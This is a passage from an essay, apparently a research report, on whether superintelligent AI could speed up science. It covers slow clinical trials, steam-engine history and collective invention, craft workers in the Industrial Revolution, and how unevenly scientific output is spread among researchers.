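Even when a drug has a large effect, researchers need just as many patients to check for rare side effects. Given the difference the zasocitinib trial found, a trial of about 145 patients would have had a 90 percent chance of showing that the drug worked better than its rival. The actual trial enrolled 606, and the drug's Phase 3 program included nearly 3,000. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A superintelligent researcher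 might predict some side effects but would have trouble proving that there were no others.

### Early markers, overlapping phases and human tissue

Researchers can also measure an early biological marker instead of waiting for the final outcome. In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood falls within weeks of effective treatment, so trials no longer have to count deaths. But a marker can improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. In a later placebo-controlled trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

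AI could search old trials for better markers. Researchers would still have to check that a change in the marker leads to longer or healthier lives, and the marker might fail for a drug that works in a new way. But a confirmed marker can shorten many later trials.

Another option is to run the phases together. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial for ALS takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate trials. The risk is paying for a large trial of a drug that does not work. If companies started every Phase 3 trial without waiting for Phase 2, they would pay for about 1.8 Phase 3 trials of drugs that fail Phase 2 for each drug that passes. Halving the Phase 2 failure rate would reduce that to about 0.5. Better predictions could therefore save time by making it affordable to overlap the phases.

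Human tissue models might improve those predictions, because animals are often a poor guide to people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that only 20 percent led to human trials. Of 83 drug therapies whose later history the reviewers could trace, regulators had approved three without caveats for the use tested and 29 for other uses.

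Instead of using a mouse, researchers can grow human liver or lung cells in tiny channels on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reviews attempts to combine such chips with computer models of the body. The combination might show that a drug would damage the human liver before anyone takes it. But a few tissues on a chip do not age for decades or form memories, and they cannot report pain, so they are much less useful for testing a drug against dementia or depression. Researchers also need results from patients to find out which of the chips' predictions to trust.

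### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how fast trials can go. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and within two days Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. Moderna gave the first volunteer an injection on 16 March and began Phase 3 on 27 July. The FDA authorized emergency use on 18 December, eleven months after the design was settled.

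The two days are slightly misleading, because scientists had already spent years learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells and how to stabilize the protein that coronaviruses use to enter them. Money did a lot to shorten the other eleven months. The US government paid for trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could overlap the trial phases and make doses early. Moderna also recruited about 30,000 volunteers in three months. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived, and accepted about two months of follow-up after the second dose for most volunteers.

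The trial was also fast because infections were so common that 196 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19 by the end of November. Of these, 185 had received the placebo and only 11 the vaccine, a difference far too large to be chance. If the virus had been rarer, the same trial could have taken years. The trial's 30,000 volunteers were still too few to reveal that the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation, mostly in young men. Doctors discovered this in 2021, after millions of people had received it.

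Urgency and money have not produced an HIV vaccine. Scientists have looked for one since the 1980s, and several large trials have failed. Finding one may depend more on ideas, because nobody knows how to make the immune system block such a variable virus.

### Ageing, harvests and wear

Some experiments are slow even when money and volunteers are plentiful. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. In human trials, the wait depends on how well the drug works. Suppose 3,000 older volunteers join a trial, half of them take the drug, and 2 percent of those not taking it die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, researchers need about 630 deaths to detect the benefit reliably, which takes almost 12 years. If it halves the death rate, they need about 65 deaths, which takes a year and a half.

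A drug that slows ageing would probably not halve deaths immediately, since it would leave existing damage in place. Researchers could look for markers of ageing in the blood instead of counting deaths, but they would still have to wait to learn whether people with better markers live longer.

Plant breeders have found ways to avoid some of the waiting. Field wheat normally gives one harvest a year, but spring wheat grown under lamps for 22 hours a day can go through up to six generations a year. This speeds up breeding, but breeders still need to test how the new variety copes with several years of real weather. Testing in more places can partly replace testing over more years. For example, breeders can plant in dry regions instead of waiting for a drought.

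Engineers speed up durability tests with heat. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Raising the temperature from 25 °C to 85 °C would then make them 64 times as fast, so a part would age as much in under four months as it normally would in 20 years. The test gives misleading results if the heat causes damage that would never happen at normal temperatures, or if parts actually fail because of something else, such as sunlight. With a better theory of how the material breaks down, engineers would know when to trust the short test.

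### Colliders and space telescopes

With the largest instruments, most of the wait comes before the experiment starts. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and preparation and construction took 15 years. The collider produced its first collisions in 2009, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson less than three years later, in 2012. A proposed successor with a 91-kilometre tunnel would probably not start running before the 2040s.

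The James Webb Space Telescope was late partly because of mistakes. NASA once hoped to launch it in 2007 but didn't do so until December 2021, at a cost of about $10 billion. A 2018 review found that human errors had contributed to the latest delays. For example, technicians had damaged valves with the wrong cleaning solvent, and fasteners had come loose in a test. NASA released the first full-colour images less than seven months after launch.

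Superintelligent engineers could catch such mistakes and might design a cheaper instrument. They could also design faster factories and tunnelling machines. But somebody would still have to build all of it, and governments would have to agree to pay.

### How fast institutions can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the abilities of AI systems. They are AI researchers who take AI seriously as a transformative technology and are founding an organization to study such bottlenecks. In medicine, one of their examples, some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group has correctly identified the bottleneck but should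 also ask what prevents companies from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how to redesign the institutions that regulate them.

History gives some reason to expect the change to be slow. Blekhman compares AI with office computers, which firms were buying in large numbers by the 1980s. Productivity gains appeared only in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganized their work around the machines. If hospitals, regulators and universities also need more than ten years, most of Amodei's five to ten years of rapid progress in biology would pass before they were ready.

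The main reply is that institutions can move faster when the gains are large enough. Governments and companies did so for the COVID-19 vaccines, and AIDS activists helped persuade the FDA to approve drugs on earlier evidence. An AI that regularly produced drugs as effective as AZT first seemed would create similar pressure for faster approval, and its successes would give regulators reason to trust its next predictions.

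Treating every drug as an emergency would be harder. Moderna's trial needed 30,000 volunteers, so a hundred trials of that size would need three million. Only a small minority of patients join trials now, so hospitals could recruit more, but they would need more nurses and doctors to look after the volunteers. Trials of very effective drugs would need fewer volunteers to show that the drugs work, though regulators would still want thousands to check that they are safe.

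## Tinkerers and craft workers in past discoveries

Slow experiments matter most when researchers can't work out the answer in advance. For most of history, people improved ships, steel and beer by tinkering, without any theory that could predict what would work.

### How tinkering produces knowledge

After each trial, a tinkerer keeps the better version and varies that one next, so small gains compound, and 35 successive improvements of 2 percent double performance.

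Small improvements add up much faster when workshops copy each other. Suppose fifty workshops each find one 2 percent improvement a year. After one year, each workshop's product is 2 percent better if they keep their discoveries secret, but 2.7 times as good if they share them and the fifty improvements are all different and work together.

Trial and error can work without anyone knowing why a change helps, but a partly right answer has to work better than a wrong one. Suppose a thief faces a lock with six dials of ten digits each. The thief needs at most 60 trials if each dial clicks at the right digit, but may need a million, too many to be practical, if the lock gives no sign until all six digits are right.

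Tinkering works best when trials are cheap, results come quickly and theory is poor. A baker can try a new dough every morning and taste it an hour later, but a company looking for a dementia drug waits years for each result and can't ethically try random variations on patients. Tinkering wastes effort where theory is good, as when an engineer can calculate the load a steel beam will carry without breaking a hundred beams.

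A tinkerer who tests one small change at a time can also get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better. Something like this happened to the steam engine in the 18th century.

### The steam engine from Newcomen to Cornwall

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, a blacksmith from Dartmouth in south-west England, built an engine that could pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Air pressure then pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam turned this movement into a pull on the pump. The engine was simple and reliable, but it burned a lot of coal because each spray cooled the cylinder and the next steam had to heat it again.

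Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot for each bushel of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, takes a bushel as 84 pounds and traces how duty rose over more than a century. At a duty of 100 million, roughly a tenth of the energy in the coal went into lifting water.

| Engine | Duty, in millions | Main source of the gain |
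|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines before 1772 | about 5 | Newcomen's design and better manufacturing |
| John Smeaton's engine, 1772 | 9.45 | Systematic trials on a model |
| James Watt's early engines | 18 | A separate vessel for condensing steam |
| Watt's mature engines | 26 | Refinements to the same design |
| Cornish engines, about 1821 | 28 on average, 47 for the best | High-pressure steam |
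| Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 50 on average, over 100 for the best | Many small changes by many engineers |

Smeaton, a civil engineer, was a methodical tinkerer. He built a small model of Newcomen's engine, varied each part in turn and found the best combination, which nearly doubled the duty. But he kept Newcomen's basic design, so every stroke still chilled the cylinder. Even with his improvements, such engines reached a duty of only 7 to 10 million.

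Watt got past this limit by working out where the heat was going. He made scientific instruments for the University of Glasgow, where he measured how much steam a model engine used and discussed heat with the chemist Joseph Black. He then designed an engine that condensed the steam in a separate cold vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and patented the idea in 1769. His mature engines needed about a third as much coal as Smeaton's for the same work.

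Watt could not build a good engine without skilled metalworkers. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) recounts that the cylinder of his first experimental engine, built in Scotland in 1768, was flimsy and fitted badly. He made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in 1774, where he could draw on one of the largest concentrations of metalworkers in Britain. The ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied accurate cylinders. When a business partner asked him about the main obstacle to building engines, Watt replied that it was always "smith-work". Newcomen, too, could not get his pump to work properly until craftsmen near Birmingham improved the valves.

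The next large gain came from Cornwall, where engineers used steam at high pressure. If an engineer closes the steam valve early in the stroke, the steam already in the cylinder keeps expanding and pushing the piston, so the engine does more work with the same amount of steam. A higher starting pressure increases this gain. Watt described this use of expansion in a letter of 1769 and tried it in an engine in 1776, according to William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844). But he used low-pressure steam, which left little room for expansion. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, combined high pressure with expansion and Watt's condenser in an engine he built in 1812.

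After that, no single person stands out. Engineers raised the pressure further, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced friction in the pumps. Arthur Woolf introduced a better valve in 1823, and Samuel Grose began insulating the hot parts in 1826. Pole wrote that the changes were so gradual that it was hard to say "when, how, or by whom" they had been made. Together, these changes roughly doubled the duty of both the average engine and the best one in little more than 20 years.

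The accepted theory would have discouraged these engineers. Many scientists still thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how an engineer named G. H. Palmer used that theory in 1838 to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had already passed that figure, so Palmer concluded that the reports must be exaggerated. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had worked out a better theory in 1824, showing that an engine can get more work from heat when the temperature difference between its hot and cold parts is larger. Hardly any engineers read him, and physicists completed the theory only around 1850.

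Carnot's book complicates the usual conclusion that practice was ahead of theory, because he worked out the principle mostly by reasoning. A superintelligent researcher in 1712 might have found it too and saved decades of trial and error, but would still have needed people who could build a boiler strong enough not to burst.

The best Cornish engines were about four times as efficient as Watt's, which were almost three times as efficient as Smeaton's. The Cornish engines used Watt's condenser, so their larger gain doesn't show that tinkering contributed more than Watt did. Nuvolari finds that their efficiency no longer rose quickly after about 1846.

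### Engineers who published their results

Cornish mine owners had a strong reason to save fuel, since their coal came by sea from Wales. From 1777 Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, supplied them with dozens of engines. They charged a third of what each engine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. Watt's patent was broad, and he refused to license it to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve the design. One of them, Jonathan Hornblower, built a two-cylinder engine in 1781 but could not develop it freely.

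Watt's patent expired in 1800, but engines did not immediately improve. The owners enjoyed their savings and neglected maintenance. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the duty, design and working methods of pumping engines in the county. Everyone could see which engines performed best and copy them. Efficiency began to rise steadily soon afterwards.

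Economists use the term "collective invention" for rival firms sharing technical information and building on what the others have learned. Robert Allen first described it among ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north of England. Between 1850 and 1875, they made their furnaces taller and their air blasts hotter in many small steps and told each other the results.

Sharing suited both mine owners and engineers in Cornwall. Investors often held stakes in several mines, so they gained when the whole district became more efficient. Managers hired engineers for one job at a time, and a high ranking in the *Reporter* helped an engineer win the next one. Experiments cost little extra because the mines needed the engines anyway.

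Patents lost much of their appeal in Cornwall. Nuvolari counts 12 Cornish patents among the 128 that Britain granted for steam engines up to 1812 (9.4 percent), but only nine among the 1,007 granted from 1813 to 1852 (0.9 percent), although Cornwall was building the most efficient engines in the country. Mine owners avoided patented designs. When Woolf tried to charge for his two-cylinder engine, most of them waited for the patent to expire in 1818, and he didn't patent his later valve. In the early 1840s James Sims's patented engine achieved the second-highest duty in the *Reporter*, yet few owners bought one.

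It is harder to show that the *Reporter* caused the improvement. Trevithick built his engine at almost the same time, and copper mining was expanding, so the owners were buying many new engines. Some of the early gain may have come from repairing neglected machines. But the years from 1800 to 1811 suggest that freedom to copy was not enough to improve engines when nobody knew which ones were worth copying.

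### Mechanics and the Industrial Revolution

Beyond the case of steam pumps in one county, economic historians have tried to measure how much Britain's industrial lead owed to skilled craft workers in general.

In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012) collected the biographies of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830. They wanted to study the less famous engineers, instrument makers and mechanics who improved other people's inventions and made them work. They included only people who had made some improvement, patented or not. The only woman in the sample was Eleanor Coade, who made artificial stone.

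Two-thirds of those whose education is known had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had gone to university. Forty percent never took out a patent. Many of them made a living by running their own business and doing better work than their competitors.

The biographies record no education for 309 of the 759 improvers. People who left a biography were also usually successful, and there is no matching sample from France or Germany. So the study shows how Britain's known improvers learned their trade, but not whether Britain had more of them than other countries. Other evidence suggests that it did. European manufacturers recruited British mechanics in large numbers, even though Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824.

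Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England to test how much skill mattered in explaining why some had large textile industries by 1831. To estimate how many skilled mechanics each county had before most factories arrived, they used the 1851 census to count men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s.

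Mechanical skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained about 70 percent of the variation in textile employment. Other things being equal, a county with 10 percent more mechanics had about 20 percent more of its men working in textiles. Gloucestershire, for example, led the wool industry in the mid-18th century but had few mechanics, and it lost the industry to West Yorkshire, which had many. Literacy, local banks and distance from coal explained very little.

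The mechanics may have been a result of the factories rather than a cause, since factories could have attracted or trained them. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the factories existed. Fees were lower where there were many skilled metalworkers. The results hardly changed. Still, 41 counties are a small sample, and places with low fees may have had other advantages that nobody measured.

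These mechanics did not work by blind trial and error. Samuel Crompton, who taught himself mechanics, spent at least six years developing his spinning machine, the mule. It had only 20 to 30 spindles until a skilled mechanic, Henry Stones, rebuilt it in metal. Within a few years, water-powered mules had as many as 400. Kelly and colleagues also object to the picture of the British as mere tinkerers, since men like Smeaton knew the practical science of their day. France had the better theorists, but British industry was ahead. The best textbook on machinery was written in 1790 by a French engineer, Gaspard de Prony, and its chapter on steam engines was better than anything in English.

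Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not think craft workers alone could have produced the Industrial Revolution. They point out that Europe had had excellent craft workers since the late Middle Ages, so if skill were enough, the Industrial Revolution should have happened centuries earlier. They expect small improvements to run into diminishing returns unless somebody occasionally finds a new principle, which fits the history of the steam engine well.

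### The readers of the Encyclopédie

Evidence from France suggests a larger role for educated people. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used sales of the *Encyclopédie*, an 18th-century French reference work, to estimate where people interested in science and technology lived. A publisher's secret list recorded about 7,000 French subscriptions to a cheaper edition from the late 1770s, though a set still cost a carpenter half a year's wages.

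Among almost 200 French cities, those with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie per person grew faster between 1750 and 1850, when France was industrializing. The link was weaker before 1750. More literate places were richer, but they did not grow faster. Educated readers may have mattered because they helped innovative industries. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms in the 1840s, firms in those industries were more productive in areas with many subscribers, while firms in older industries were not.

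Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* as a sign that a city had people who could understand new technology and put it to use. They don't claim that the book itself made cities grow. Subscribers were also rich, so money might explain the growth. But they find that cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. Culture or local institutions could still have encouraged both reading and industry.

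The British and French results can be reconciled. French manufacturers at first mostly adopted British machines, and educated owners were more likely to hear of these machines and see their value. The manufacturers then hired thousands of British workers who knew how to build and run them. Neither study finds that the literacy of ordinary people predicted industrial growth. In both countries the people who mattered were a minority, though a far larger one than a handful of geniuses.

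### Craft workers in science

A mechanic can improve a pump without discovering anything about nature, but in *A People's History of Science*, Conner (2005) argues that ordinary working people also laid much of the foundation of science. The people he celebrates include Polynesian navigators, miners, midwives, dyers, glassblowers and clockmakers (Kirkus Reviews, *A People's History of Science*). In his account, educated men learned from them and often took the credit.

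Magnetism is a good example of what craft workers contributed. Robert Norman, a former sailor who made compasses in London, needed them to be accurate, which led him to discover that a balanced needle tilts downwards once magnetized. He built an instrument to measure the angle and published the result in 1581. In 1600 the physician William Gilbert published the most famous early book on magnetism. He used Norman's work to explain the tilt, concluding that the Earth itself is a giant magnet.

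The historian Edgar Zilsel made Conner's argument in the 1940s. He argued that modern science began when scholars took up the experimental methods of skilled craft workers. Another historian, A. Rupert Hall, replied in 1959 that craft workers had supplied problems, facts and instruments, while scholars had created the new theories. Craft skills had also existed for centuries without producing anything like Newton's physics. Meisenzahl and Mokyr raise the same objection about industry.

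Publishers Weekly's review of Conner's *A People's History of Science* calls the book persuasive but says it covers too much in too little space. Because the book collects examples of neglected workers, it also can't show what share of all discoveries they made. Conner concedes that nobody can credit artisans directly with quantum theory or the structure of DNA.

Conner is right that the records leave out much of what craft workers did. Citation counts, the usual way to compare the influence of great and ordinary scientists, miss almost all of it because most craft workers published nothing. The Cornish engineers, who published tables of coal consumption, were an exception.

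### Instruments that users invented

Scientists themselves have done a lot of tinkering, especially with their instruments. In 1976 Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study of 111 innovations in four kinds of scientific instrument, including the electron microscope and the gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a mixture. Users of the instruments, usually scientists who needed the improvements for research, had invented, prototyped and tested about 80 percent of the innovations. Manufacturers typically came in later and made the instruments more reliable and easier to sell.

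Users have an advantage because they know what they cannot yet measure and can test a change the same day in their own laboratory. Amodei argues that a few discoveries, mostly tools, drive more than half of progress in biology. If users invent most improvements to instruments, a superintelligent researcher with no laboratory would be badly placed to invent the next one. But the users von Hippel studied were mostly trained scientists, so his study supports the value of hands-on work without showing that theory was unnecessary. The electron microscope, for example, depended on physicists' knowledge that magnetic fields can focus a beam of electrons.

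### Outsiders and first-time authors

Many famous discoveries came from people outside professional science. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* mentions a draper who first saw bacteria, a clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea, and a musician who discovered Uranus. All three built or improved their own instruments. The draper, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, ground lenses better than those of most scholars.

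A more recent example is Eric Betzig, who left Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in the 1990s. In 2005 he and Harald Hess built a new kind of microscope in Hess's living room, with about $25,000 worth of parts from eBay. It could show details too small for an ordinary light microscope, and Betzig later shared a Nobel Prize. Betzig was an expert, though, with a doctorate in physics and years of experience working on microscopes.

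The essay defines outsiders broadly enough to include Werner Heisenberg, a professional physicist who formulated the uncertainty principle at 25. It mainly argues that outsiders are good at replacing an old theory because they are less attached to it. It also cites newcomers who publish influential work after an eminent scientist dies. This argument supports fresh thinking more than tinkering, and it would apply to an AI only if the AI learned from the profession's papers without adopting the profession's assumptions.

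A list of successful outsiders leaves out those who failed. A better test comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies posted research problems they had not solved. Between 2001 and 2004, 26 companies posted 166 problems, and outside scientists solved 30 percent within six months. Solvers were more likely to succeed on problems further from their own fields. An engineer who worked with concrete used vibration, a common construction technique, to solve a problem with oil contamination. But the companies' own experts had already solved the problems that suited them, so the ones they posted probably favored people with different knowledge.

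In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) used a much larger sample of more than 28 million papers from 1971 to 2020 to study whether teams with more first-time authors produced more disruptive work. By their measure, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on.

Teams with more beginners scored higher on disruption in every decade and in all 146 disciplines with enough data. Their papers also combined sources that authors rarely cite together. But the correlation between the share of beginners and disruption was only 0.11, so the share accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. Teams with more beginners also received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive papers did well.

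Most first-time authors are probably students, not tinkerers or amateurs. Students may be more open to new ideas, or supervisors may give them the unusual projects. Some apparent beginners may be experienced authors whose earlier papers the database failed to link to them. The study is weak evidence that inexperience helps, and it provides almost no evidence about hands-on work.

### Discoveries that needed theory first

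Tinkerers could not make some discoveries because an almost-right version showed no sign of working. Works in Progress gives lasers and MRI scanners as examples of technologies that depended on quantum theory.

In 1917 Einstein used quantum ideas to show that light can make an excited atom give off more light of exactly the same kind. A laser uses this effect to build up a beam, but only if more atoms are in the excited state than in the lower state they drop to when they give off light. Ordinary hot materials never reach that condition, so improving lamps would only have produced brighter lamps. Physicists who understood the theory knew to aim for that condition, and the first laser worked in 1960.

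A doctor would have been even less likely to discover MRI by adjusting an X-ray machine. Some atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen, behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field they absorb and give off radio waves at a particular frequency, and engineers use these signals to make pictures of the body. Nobody would surround a patient with a powerful magnet and measure radio waves without first knowing how nuclei behave.

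The first nuclear reactor also needed theory. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite blocks and uranium. A chain reaction in such a stack dies out if the stack is too small. The team could tell it was getting closer by measuring neutrons as the stack grew, but it knew to measure them only because of theory. Someone who didn't know the theory couldn't have told from looking at the pile of black bricks that the reactor was nearly finished.

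Progress often alternates between theory and tinkering. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the laboratory two decades later. Guglielmo Marconi, who had no university degree, then increased their range by trying different antennas. Many physicists thought radio waves could not cross an ocean, because they expected the waves to travel in straight lines and leave the Earth's curved surface. Marconi tried anyway, and in 1901 he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic. Scientists later found that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back down. Without Marconi's attempt, they might have taken much longer to look for this layer.

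### Tinkering by machine

This history supports two different forecasts for AI. One is that superintelligent researchers would still need large numbers of physical trials. The Cornish engineers improved their machines for decades, although the accepted theory implied that such improvements were impossible. An AI trained on the scientific writing of 1838 might well have repeated Palmer's calculation. It would also have lacked tacit knowledge, such as how to judge the heat of a furnace.

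On the other reading, AI systems could tinker too, and do it better than people. Superintelligent researchers could combine theory with trial and error, both of which helped chemists find a way to make ammonia, the main ingredient of nitrogen fertilizer. Fritz Haber used the theory of chemical reactions to work out the pressures and temperatures needed. But chemists could not use theory to predict which catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, would be both effective and cheap. Alwin Mittasch and his team at the German company BASF therefore tested about 2,500 materials in some 6,500 experiments between 1909 and 1912, and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances.

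The fuel-cell laboratory CRESt ran about 40 tests a day. At that rate, robots would finish Mittasch's 6,500 experiments in less than six months instead of about three years, and ten such laboratories would need little more than two weeks. The comparison is rough because fuel-cell and ammonia tests differ, but machines can clearly speed up this kind of work. Better theory could also rule out many of the 2,500 materials before testing.

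AI systems would be especially good at sharing results. The *Engine Reporter* came out once a month, and an engineer had to read it, understand it and wait for the next engine. Copies of an AI could see every result from every laboratory within seconds, including the failures, which people seldom publish. That would help most within a single organization, because rival companies might keep their results secret, as Boulton and Watt would have done. The Cornish investors shared because they owned parts of each other's mines, and AI companies may not have a similar reason to share.

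An AI would still need time to tinker, trying one change after another. Cornish engines ran day and night, and engineers often learned what was wrong with a new part only after long use. An AI testing new valves would also have to wait, unless it had a reliable way to make them wear faster.

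## How unevenly scientific output is spread among researchers

No single person stands out in the later history of the Cornish engine, but one technology can't show whether science usually works that way. In modern science, paper and citation counts are available for millions of people, and they are extremely uneven. People have argued for more than fifty years about whether this means a small elite does most of the work that matters.

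### Lotka's law

Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, published the first well-known count in 1926. He took the names beginning with A or B in a ten-year index of chemistry papers and counted how many people had written one paper, how many had written two, and so on. *Lotka's law* (Black 2004) gives the number of authors with n papers as about 1/n^a times the number with one paper, where a is often close to 2. If a is exactly 2, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three, 4 have five and 1 has ten.

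Under Lotka's law, about 60 percent of authors have only one paper, because the fractions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to about 1.64, and 1 divided by 1.64 is 0.61. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) also gives the 60 percent figure. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6 percent of authors with ten or more produce 45 percent of the total.

Since many papers are unimportant, Lotka also used a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900. *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014) gives his value of a as 2.02 for these physicists and 1.89 for the chemists, so important work was spread about as unevenly as ordinary papers. But the history named more than 1,300 physicists, most for a single contribution. One was Heinrich Kayser, who coined the word "adsorption" for the way gases stick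 to surfaces. The science blog Nintil mentions him as a useful physicist whom hardly anyone remembers.

Lotka's law is only approximate. Lotka credited just the senior author of each joint paper, and he fitted a straight line to the logarithms of his data, a method statisticians have since found unreliable, according to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016). Some subjects deviate widely from the law. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* counts 14,660 people who have published on online medical consultations. Only 2.1 percent of them had three or more papers on the subject, while the law would predict 24 percent. Many of the others probably publish mainly on something else.

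### Shockley's eight abilities

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain the unevenness in 1957. He had counted papers and patents by scientists at several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that most had few while a small number had a great many. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight abilities he thought a scientist needs to produce a paper:

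1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognizing a worthwhile result
4. knowing when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. being determined enough to submit the paper to a journal
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

A scientist who fails at any step publishes nothing, so Shockley multiplied the eight abilities together. Somebody 50 percent better than average at all eight would be 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as productive as average. If they were only half as good as average at one of the eight, they would be about 8.5 times as productive. If half of all scientists are above average at each step, and the abilities are independent, only one scientist in 256 is above average at all eight.

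The model explains how modest differences between people can lead to very large differences in output. Shockley also used it to argue that laboratories should compete harder for the best researchers, who earned perhaps 50 to 100 percent more than average but produced ten times as much.

However, a scientist who has good ideas but writes badly can team up with one who writes well, and a group of ordinary scientists with different strengths may match a star. The model is also a poor guide to superintelligent researchers, because it implies that somebody ten times as good at choosing problems will publish ten times as much, however long the experiments take. Output may rise roughly in proportion to skill across the small differences between people, but Jones's bottlenecks would matter much more for larger differences.

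Output can also become very uneven among equally able researchers. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that cumulative advantage, in which each success makes the next one more likely, leads to the same kind of distribution. Suppose two equally good chemists have written one paper each, and each one's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to the number they have already written. When they have written 100 papers between them, there is a one in five chance that one has written at least nine times as many as the other.

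### The 1 percent who publish every year

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found that 150,608 of the roughly 15.2 million people who published something between 1996 and 2011, or 1 percent, published in all 16 years. These researchers wrote or co-wrote 42 percent of all papers and 87 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations (2,778 of 3,190).

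The 87 percent can overstate the core's share of the work, because it counts a paper with twenty authors even if only one of them belongs to the core. In many laboratories the head's name goes on every paper, while students and technicians do much of the work. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that many people outside the core may be trainees or support staff, and suggest that science may be exploiting millions of young researchers without offering most of them a lasting career.

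The 1 percent figure is also misleading because the 15.2 million include everyone who published even one paper. More than half published in only one of the 16 years. Among the more established scientists, the roughly 1.2 million who published in at least eight of those years, the core makes up 12 percent.

The core is influential partly because its members publish more papers. The median member had 94, compared with one for everybody else. Among people with the same number of papers, those in the core tended to have more citations, but only if they had written more than about 50 papers.

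### The Newton and Ortega hypotheses

The Ortega hypothesis is that major scientific advances depend on the modest work of many ordinary scientists. A paper with 1,000 citations, for example, might depend on dozens of obscure ones. The hypothesis is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "fabulously mediocre" men. The name is a little unfair to Ortega, who thought that such people could work successfully only within a framework that geniuses had created.

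The opposing view, the Newton hypothesis, is that science advances mainly through a small elite building on one another's work. The name refers to Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the two hypotheses in 1972. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 leading physicists and looked up the researchers it cited. The table gives their results as Nintil reports them.

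| Group | Share of the field | Share of the references |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists at the top nine departments | 21% | 60% |
| Physicists with at least one award | 26% | 70% |
| Physicists with more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% |

Each group received roughly three to five times as many references as expected for its size. Less successful papers also relied heavily on the elite. Most published work had little visible influence. Of the papers that *Physical Review*, a leading journal, published in 1963, 47 percent received one citation or none in 1966.

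The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists, perhaps with half as many new PhDs each year. They knew that 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but thought that others could easily have done it. It would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, one of the physicists who proposed quarks, but not somebody he had cited once. They made the same argument about technicians, who did necessary work but had many possible substitutes.

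This argument has a gap, because a hospital that can replace any one of its nurses still can't manage without half of them. The Coles' argument is stronger for physicists whom nobody cited, since the leading papers apparently did not depend on their work. But to save money on these physicists, universities would have to identify them before hiring them.

Stephen Cole later found evidence that universities could not hire the best candidates first. In 1985 he and Meyer compared physicists who had become assistant professors at different times between 1963 and 1975, a period when hiring rose and then fell. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45 percent received no citations during the 11 years of the study. The share of physicists with cited work hardly changed over the period, although it should have fallen when hiring expanded and risen when it shrank if universities had been hiring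 the best candidates first.

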